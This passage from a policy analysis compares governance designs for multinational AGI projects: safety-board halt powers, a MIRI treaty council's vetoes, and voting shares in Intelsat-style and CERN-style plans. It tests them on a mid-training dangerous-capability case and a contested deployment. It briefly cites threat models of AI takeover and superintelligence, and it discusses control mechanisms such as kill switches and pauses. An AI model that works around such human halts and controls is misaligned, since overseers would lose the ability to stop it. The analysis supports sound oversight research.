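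The president could also halt any training run without asking the board. This would be useful for dangers that engineers can't see, such as a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. Because the data centers would have no connection to outside networks, the president couldn't use a remote switch and would have to act through the designated person inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't explain what would happen if that person refused. The proposal also doesn't let the president restart a run that the board has stopped.

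An employee who is a spy or opposes the project could abuse the power to halt training. One alternative is to let staff only request a pause, and require the compliance or risk team to consider the request quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that even a short review might take too long, because nobody has ruled out that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. The most cautious policy is therefore to let everyone stop a run, and to limit the damage from sabotage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A ten-week run would lose about 0.06 percent of its training time to a one-hour false alarm. That seems a small loss, but the proposal doesn't limit the number of alarms, so a determined saboteur could raise one after another.

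All of this depends on the government obeying its own law. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power largely outside the proposal's scope, but does advise the project to plan for an attempted coup by insiders. If the president misused the project, the board's order would have to be enforced against the president, who had nominated the board's members.

### The treaty council

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley propose halting general AI progress until researchers know how to continue safely, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they aim to stop development before it reaches an AGI that could automate AI research. They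 suggest the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one condition for lifting the restrictions, so a joint laboratory might come after their agreement.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would check the code and methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. Unlike Miotti's draft treaty, the agreement would let people keep using existing larger models, but would limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

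Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, though it could admit others. It would set policy and the budget, and approve inspections of suspected sites at short notice. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training, test models and define which research is forbidden. The council would appoint its head, the Director-General, for four years.

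All the council's decisions would require consensus, and each member could also veto decisions by the technical body. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Other countries would have to obey the rules without a vote. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council members agreed on it. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

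### What a veto can undo

The draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and does not distinguish between stricter and looser limits. For example, China could block an increase in the training limit to 10^25 FLOP, and the United States could block a cut to 10^23.

| Change | Who starts it | Can one council member undo it? | What applies in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
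| Looser limit | Technical body | Yes | Apparently the old limit |
| Tighter limit | Technical body | Yes | Apparently the old limit |
| Emergency change, in practice a tighter limit | Director-General | Yes, after thirty days and possibly sooner | The new limit |
| Pause of a training run | Technical body | Apparently yes | The pause |
| Amendment to the agreement | Council | Yes, by withholding consent | The existing text |

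Under the draft, the technical body "proposes" ordinary changes. Only emergency changes explicitly take effect at once, so the old limit presumably stays in force while council members consider a proposal. The draft sets no deadline for using the veto.

The Director-General can make emergency changes to the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research when waiting would create a security risk. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. It is unclear whether a member could veto a change sooner. Under the emergency rule, such changes remain in effect for thirty days, but the general veto has no exception for them. MIRI's phrase "up to thirty days" fits either reading. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General could declare the same emergency again on the thirty-first day.

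Suppose somebody discovers a training method that makes a run of 10^23 FLOP as dangerous as one a hundred times larger. The Director-General immediately cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^22. The United States wants to keep the new limit but China doesn't, so after thirty days the limit returns to 10^24. Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. In this case, the same requirement would also prevent the lower limit from lasting more than thirty days.

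The inspectors would make up for much of this weakness, because every new run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from both countries and the American inspectors could still refuse such runs one at a time. A veto against tighter rules would do more damage in areas that don't need the inspectors' approval, such as small training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and research on better methods.

The veto could also do damage once a run has started. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. But a pause order is also a decision by the technical body, and it isn't one of the emergency changes that last thirty days, so the draft, read literally, would let the United States veto a pause of an American company's run on the day it was ordered. The inspectors approve a run before training begins, and the draft doesn't say that they can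 withdraw their approval later. Each country would therefore have much more power to prevent a run than to stop one. Exempting pause orders from the veto would fix this.

The council must also agree by consensus to a short-notice inspection for suspected cheating, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. Scher and colleagues would rely on the two countries' intelligence services to detect violations. As a last resort, either country could sabotage or bomb the other's data center to prevent superintelligence. The council would review the attack but wouldn't have to approve it beforehand, so the strongest power to stop AI development would remain with individual states.

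### How the two rules treat disagreement

A model doesn't advance if the safety board is divided, and the existing limits stay in force if the treaty council is divided. The treaty's rule is also cautious because its limits are strict from the start. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much computing power as the agreement would allow for a new model.

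Like MAGIC's threshold, the treaty's limit would become less strict as training methods improved, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research on better methods. MIRI suggested in December 2025 that better methods might bring gains as high as sixtyfold a year for developers catching up with existing models. If the research ban failed to stop this progress, the council would have to keep lowering the limit, and either member could refuse. The safety board's checkpoints avoid this problem because any new model within the board's jurisdiction has to pass them, however little computing power it needed.

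The board would also have more control over how the project uses its models. The treaty mainly covers training and would let people keep running existing AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments will also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive monitoring. This warning is more pressing for the models of late 2026.

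### Moving the designs into a joint laboratory

The main changes to the safety board concern appointments and law. Other countries would have little reason to trust members chosen by the American president and Senate. Each founder could instead nominate one expert, subject to approval by the others, and a limit on seats per country could replace the limit per party. With nine seats and a two-thirds threshold, six members would have to approve each step and four could stop it. In Intelsat for AGI, this would take the decision to start a training run away from the American majority. The experts would need fixed terms and protection from dismissal, or they might vote as their governments told them to.

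An act of Congress couldn't reliably bind a data center in Japan or the Netherlands, so the founding treaty would have to create the board's powers. Each country with a data center would also need a law letting its courts enforce the board's orders. American law would remain a weak point because, as Bostrom notes, Congress can override a treaty with a later law, so the founders might also want a physical control, such as a share of the keys to the model weights.

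The president's power to halt training is harder to transfer. If all nine founders' leaders had it, any one of them could stop a dangerous run immediately. But restarting the run would take six board votes, so a leader could use the halt to bargain over something unrelated. The founders could make a leader's halt expire after a few days unless the board extended it. The employees' power to halt a run would also cause more suspicion in a laboratory with staff from rival countries, and honest employees would need legal protection in each of those countries. Even in the United States, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, it is untested whether whistleblower law protects people who use an agency's internal dissent channel.

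The treaty council already has an international legal basis, but its rules would first have to permit the laboratory. The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as safety tests and medical technology, subject to the veto, but a laboratory training frontier models would probably need an amendment. The technical body would then supervise a project owned by the governments that appoint its head and fund it, so it would need more independence than the draft gives it.

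Consensus would also become harder to reach in a larger council. If each member had an independent 10 percent chance of blocking a proposal, a council of two would pass 81 percent of proposals and a council of nine would pass 39 percent. This difficulty is helpful when a proposal would relax a limit but harmful when it would tighten one. A joint laboratory could therefore let any member veto a looser limit, but keep a tighter limit or a pause in force unless a supermajority reversed it.

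### Objections to the agreement

The most obvious objection is that rivals won't sign. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) replies that enemies have often joined forces against a greater danger, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. It also concedes that superintelligence isn't a hostile state and that the threat may not yet be clear enough. The historical comparison supports a short agreement better than a long one, because the longest of MIRI's seven examples lasted ten years and the halt might have to last for decades.

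Countries that stay outside could also build superintelligence themselves. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter them. This answer is strongest while AI development needs large numbers of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement relies on this need and that it may not last.

Others think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the research needed to make more advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough to be given it. They accept that keeping track of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

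Even if the two governments agree, they would face a practical obstacle, because the draft assumes that each can send inspectors with the authority to approve or refuse a training run. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release. An executive order from June 2026 began to set up classified evaluations focused on cyber risks, but they are voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead them. China has no clearly empowered evaluator either, so each government would first have to decide which of its agencies could refuse a run.

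## The proposals side by side: two test cases and the gaps they show

Six proposals would let several countries share influence over an organization that develops advanced AI. In the table, "not specified" means the proposal doesn't settle the matter.

| Proposal | Vote weights | Who can block | Control of training | Control of deployment | Safety authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; another institution would set standards |
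| MAGIC (2023) | Not specified | Not specified | The laboratory stops if it can't prove safety; decision-maker not specified | Someone verifies results before release; decision-maker not specified | Not specified |
| CERN for AI (2025) | Partly by investment; formula not specified | A large enough minority on major decisions; size not specified | Member countries approve significant scaling; the Executive Director controls the rest | Member countries approve significant releases | Not specified; expert boards advise and audit |
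| Open Global Investment (2025) | By shares, some of which may carry extra votes | The company and the host government | The company, unless the host government forbids it | The company, unless the host government forbids it | The host government |
| Bridge-power partnership (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Appointed leaders under state oversight; approval of runs not specified | Founding members choose the method; voting rule not specified | Not specified |
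| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | By equity, with 52 percent for the United States | The United States; also any four founders on major decisions, in the main proposal | An ordinary majority by default, which means the United States | Two-thirds of votes, plus two-thirds of founders in the main proposal | Not specified |

Open Global Investment has an entry in every column because it relies on existing company law and government powers. Intelsat for AGI is the most detailed of the plans that need a new charter.

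The bridge-power plan came out more than two years after the Collaborative and leaves almost as much undecided. In an August summary, Uppsala University (2026) suggests that a small group of countries could begin by sharing the costs, access and key decisions, and admit others later. According to the summary, European arrangements such as free movement for researchers and the Horizon Europe research fund would make this easier. The founders would still have to agree on how to make the key decisions and how much say later members would get.

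### A dangerous capability halfway through training

Suppose a twelve-week training run is half finished when evaluators report that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that controls power grids. The largest member wants to finish the run anyway. Where a proposal doesn't fix the shares, "the largest member" means the country that pays the most. Open Global Investment has no member states, so its closest equivalents are the host government and the largest shareholder.

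| Proposal | Who may halt the run | Who may restart it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; the run probably continues |
| MAGIC | The laboratory; decision-maker not specified | Not specified, but only after new evidence | The safety rule requires a stop, but someone has to apply it |
| CERN for AI | The Executive Director | The Executive Director, unless this counts as a significant scaling decision | The run continues |
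| Open Global Investment | The company or the host government | The company, once the government lifts any order | The run continues |
| Bridge-power partnership | Not specified; probably the appointed leaders | Not specified; probably the appointed leaders | Not specified; the run probably continues |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States; perhaps founders with kill switches | The United States; not specified after a founder uses a switch | The run continues |

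Intelsat for AGI makes it easiest for the largest member to get its way, because the United States can use its majority to refuse a pause unless an agreed scaling policy already requires one.

The company that trains the model might also stop, since it could have its own safety policy. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The draft treaty doesn't give contractors a right to halt work, but it makes the choice of contractor a major decision. Once enough other shares carry votes, the United States would therefore need its partners' support to replace a company that refused to continue. A cautious contractor could then hold up a run that the other eight founders couldn't stop by voting. This protection would be weaker if the project had already hired a second company willing to take over.

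In CERN for AI, the largest contributor has little control over a run that has already begun. That country can't order the run to resume if the Executive Director stops it, and the other members can't intervene quickly either if the Executive Director lets it continue.

The warning might also reach them slowly. Petropoulos and colleagues would have a panel of independent experts evaluate each program throughout its life, but the panel would advise the Director of Research, whom the Executive Director can dismiss. They do say that hiding information without a clear security reason should be a red flag that could end a program. This gives staff a reason to report the problem but gives governments no way to act on the report.

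MAGIC's safety rule clearly favors stopping the run. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* also proposes putting the facility in a neutral location, such as Singapore. The largest member then wouldn't control the buildings or the electricity supply, so it would find it harder to keep a run going against the laboratory's orders than the United States would with a data center on American soil. Singapore's government could cut the power itself, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether it would be allowed to.

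The bridge-power partnership might unintentionally give some members a physical veto. Abecassis and colleagues describe a French-British project on federated learning, in which several computing centers jointly train one model while each keeps control of its own data and machines. If the partnership trained its models this way, a worried country could withdraw its center. Whether training could continue would depend on how much of the computing power that country supplied. Countries without a center couldn't do this, and the plan calls for fewer core facilities than members.

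A foreign company could have similar power. The partnership could begin by renting computing capacity, though Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider might cut off access during a political conflict. The provider could also do so because it considered the run dangerous, which would give an outsider more power to stop the run than most members had.

In Open Global Investment, the host government can halt the run if the largest shareholder wants to continue. If the host government itself wants to continue, the company's board can still stop the run, but other governments have to rely on the board's judgment. Bostrom mentions that an oversight board could continuously monitor the company. Its members would probably hear the evaluators' warning early, but he doesn't specify what they could do about it.

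The Collaborative would need outside help. Ho and colleagues expect international standard-setting to be slow and suggest that the Governance Organization work with expert bodies that move faster. Such a body could define a dangerous level of hacking ability before the run began, but the Collaborative could still continue the run after failing the test.

A training run continues until someone stops it, so indecision usually helps the member that wants to continue. Bostrom's optional kill switch is an exception, since a group of countries could stop the data centers by withholding their signed messages. This works only if officials choose to send each message, because if software sent the messages automatically, indecision would again let the run continue.

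None of the six proposals sets a deadline for deciding whether to continue a suspect run. The two designs for safety powers do set some deadlines. The design with a safety board gives an employee an hour to explain a halt, and the draft treaty gives the council thirty days to approve an emergency limit.

The power to restart a run matters almost as much as the power to halt it. In CERN for AI, the Executive Director might stop the run and resume it a few days later after a call from the largest contributor. The charter could instead let the Executive Director halt a run alone but require the Scaling and Deployment Board's consent to resume it. This would give the board, which is otherwise advisory, binding authority over restarts but not over the rest of the laboratory's work.

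### Deploying a model over most members' objections

Now suppose the project has a finished model. The largest member wants to sell access to it, but most of the others think the tests were inadequate.

Where members vote on deployment, the result depends on the largest member's share of the votes as well as on how many others object. If approval requires a share *q* of all votes and the largest member, with a share *s*, votes in favor, the objectors need more than (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*) of the remaining votes to block deployment. The table assumes a two-thirds threshold.

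| Largest member's share | Share of the others' votes needed to block |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 41.7% |
| 33.3% | More than 50% |
| 40% | More than 55.6% |
| 52% | More than 69.4% |
| 57.8% | More than 78.9% |
| 66.7% or more | Impossible |

A bare majority of the other members' votes is therefore enough only if the largest member has no more than a third of all votes. In Intelsat for AGI, the United States has 52 percent when every share carries a vote, so the objectors need nearly 70 percent of the other members' votes.

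Suppose five of the eight other founders object to the United States deploying the model, along with countries that hold 60 percent of the votes outside the founding group. If the eight have equal shares, the objectors hold about 29 votes out of 100. That is a clear majority of the other members' votes but less than the third needed to block deployment, so the United States could deploy the model under the draft treaty. Under the main proposal it could not, because only four of the nine founders, including itself, would support deployment. The outcomes differ because the treaty omits the founder count.

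CERN for AI would protect the objectors better if its largest contributor provided a modest share of the funding. Suppose 33 countries divide half the votes equally and half by investment, and the largest contributor provides 25 percent of the members' investment. It would have about 14 percent of the votes. If approval required a two-thirds majority, the objectors could block the release with about 39 percent of the remaining votes, but only if the release counted as significant.

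In Open Global Investment, if the largest shareholder wants to sell the model, the other shareholders have to persuade the board or the host government to stop the sale.

The objectors are in a weaker position if the host government wants the model, perhaps for its armed forces. The company could refuse, but Bostrom notes that the US government can use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their capabilities and give priority to government orders. If it did this for AI models, the company's half of the dual veto might have little effect. A foreign sales ban wouldn't keep the model from the American military either.

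The texts of the other three plans don't settle the dispute.

- In the bridge-power plan, a note says that "partnership members" may determine deployment strategies according to their uses, their sovereignty and the cost. This could mean that the members decide together or that each decides for itself. If each country has its own copy, the largest member can deploy the model whatever the others think.
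- In MAGIC, someone first has to verify that the model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues also describe member states deploying general-purpose systems and sharing the profits. They don't specify whether one state could do so while the others objected.
- In the Collaborative, the members might be arguing about a product that is already on sale. If the Collaborative had bought access from a company, its members could refuse to distribute the model to their own citizens, but the company could continue selling it to other customers.

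A vote before deployment also can't permanently settle whether a model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after a million people have used it. Members therefore need a way to withdraw a model that seemed safe when they approved it.

The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI covers when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one. The United States could refuse a withdrawal whether it counted as an ordinary decision or as a deployment decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes. Its partners might be able to block a model before deployment, but they could not remove it afterward without US agreement. CERN for AI could have a similar problem if withdrawal required a supermajority, since a minority that profited from the model could keep it in use.

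Temporary approval would solve this problem for models that the project runs itself. Members could approve deployment for six months, after which the model would go offline unless two-thirds voted to renew the approval.

### What the proposals tend to leave out

The proposals specify votes somewhat more often than safety powers. Three of the six give at least a basis for dividing votes, while only Open Global Investment has a safety authority whose judgment is binding. The difference disappears if we count only plans with exact voting shares, because Intelsat for AGI is the only one.

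This may have a practical explanation. Drafters can borrow voting rules from existing organizations, and governments are likely to ask early how much influence their money would buy. It is harder to win support for a safety authority, since its main effect would be to stop something that members had paid for. But drafters could borrow rules for a safety authority too, as Hastings-Woodhouse did from American nuclear regulators.

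The proposals also explain how decisions are approved more fully than how disagreements are resolved. MAGIC requires proof of safety, CERN for AI and Intelsat for AGI require a supermajority for certain decisions, and Open Global Investment lets the company proceed unless the government objects. Only two of the six address what happens when decision-makers can't agree or don't know enough. MAGIC would wait for new evidence. CERN for AI has a tie-breaker that helps only with ordinary decisions.

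Of these proposals, only Intelsat for AGI gives more attention to deployment than to training. CERN for AI and Open Global Investment each give the same bodies control over both. Hausenloy and colleagues go into more detail about stopping training than about releasing models.

Whether members get a vote depends more consistently on whether the decision is scheduled. CERN for AI lets member countries vote before a large run and before a significant release. Intelsat for AGI lets partners vote before deployment. Neither plan gives them a vote when a problem appears during a run. Shareholders in Open Global Investment are in much the same position, and only the host government can intervene from outside at any time.

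Drafters could therefore list the events that trigger an automatic pause, such as a failed test for hacking ability, and require the existing deployment vote to restart. This limited change would not require renegotiating the shares. In Intelsat for AGI, the United States would then need its partners' votes to resume a suspect run, at least under the main proposal, but it could still start routine runs alone. The partners would also want a say in choosing the evaluators.

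### Criticism of joint projects in general

Sastry and co-authors wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it was far from clear that existing plans for a joint project had a satisfactory governance structure. That was fair to say of the Collaborative and MAGIC, neither of which can settle either test case. Ho and colleagues had similarly written in 2023 that it was unclear which institutional processes would make their own Governance Organization both legitimate and effective while persuading important participants to join.

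Later proposals partly answer the criticism. Petropoulos and colleagues assign most of the important tasks to named bodies, but leave out the numbers and an emergency procedure. Intelsat for AGI includes the numbers, and its founder count would settle the disputed deployment. But it fails the case of the dangerous training run, because the member that wants to continue can outvote everyone else. Open Global Investment names a person or body that can act in both cases, but that person or body works for one government or one company, so other countries may not be satisfied with the structure. The bridge-power plan hardly answers the criticism.

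Bostrom raises a different problem for all such plans. He expects governance structures to come under great strain as AI approaches rapid self-improvement, because the stakes will be extremely high and conditions will change fast. A structure therefore has to survive this period and keep the support of the people who could destroy it, as well as work well when everyone follows the rules. For instance, the founder count in Intelsat for AGI might settle a dispute over a commercial product, but it would be under much more pressure if the United States thought deploying a model would give it a decisive military advantage.

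Bostrom also doubts that new international organizations can be ready in time. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body proposed a scientific panel, training programs and ways to coordinate as first steps, which he describes as relatively modest. He thinks turning them into something stronger could take years or decades, and that the result might still be slow and lack technical skill. This objection is weaker against a small group of founders than against a global body, as Intelsat's fast start shows.

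Deadlock in a joint AGI project would do more harm if the project had competitors. Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built Intersputnik as a rival to the original Intelsat. If the AGI project had a similar rival, its largest member could claim that any delay to a suspect run was dangerous. That is one reason to settle the rules for a pause before anyone needs one.

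Forethought acknowledges this tension when it compares an international project with other options. One disadvantage it lists relative to a US-only project is that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind, or lead to incompetence that ends in an AI takeover. It expects Intelsat for AGI to be more feasible than a UN-led project and less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China. A large American share reduces the risk of stalemate but also the partners' ability to stop a mistake, so its benefit depends on whether deadlock or a reckless majority is the greater danger.

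Several other comparisons appeared in 2025. Bostrom compares Open Global Investment with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat models. Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for bridge powers to get frontier AI: buying access to closed models, adopting open ones, supporting national companies and forming a partnership. They judge each by its competitiveness, cost and how well it protects sovereignty. Belfield compares an American-led partnership of allies and companies with projects led by technology companies or individual states.

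In all of these comparisons, the authors at least tentatively favor their own proposal and credit it with benefits that depend on how members make decisions. Abecassis and colleagues, for example, argue that a partnership would strengthen sovereignty through "collective governance", but it might weaken the sovereignty of a country that other members regularly outvote. Forethought similarly counts limits on any single country's power as an advantage of an international project, but the draft treaty leaves out the founder count that would provide much of that limit. These comparisons help in judging cost and feasibility, but they can't show that a plan would share power well until its authors settle the voting rules.

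Belfield's wider plan relies less on votes inside the project. National regulators could assess risks and approve training runs in advance, require reports on how data centers are used, and control the release of finished models. An international agency would check that countries had adequate regulation, and countries without certification couldn't import advanced chips. Approval before release would address the disputed deployment directly. Approval before training would help less with a danger that appears during the run, unless regulators could also withdraw approval. In an American-led project, the US regulator might then have to stop a run that its own government wanted to finish.
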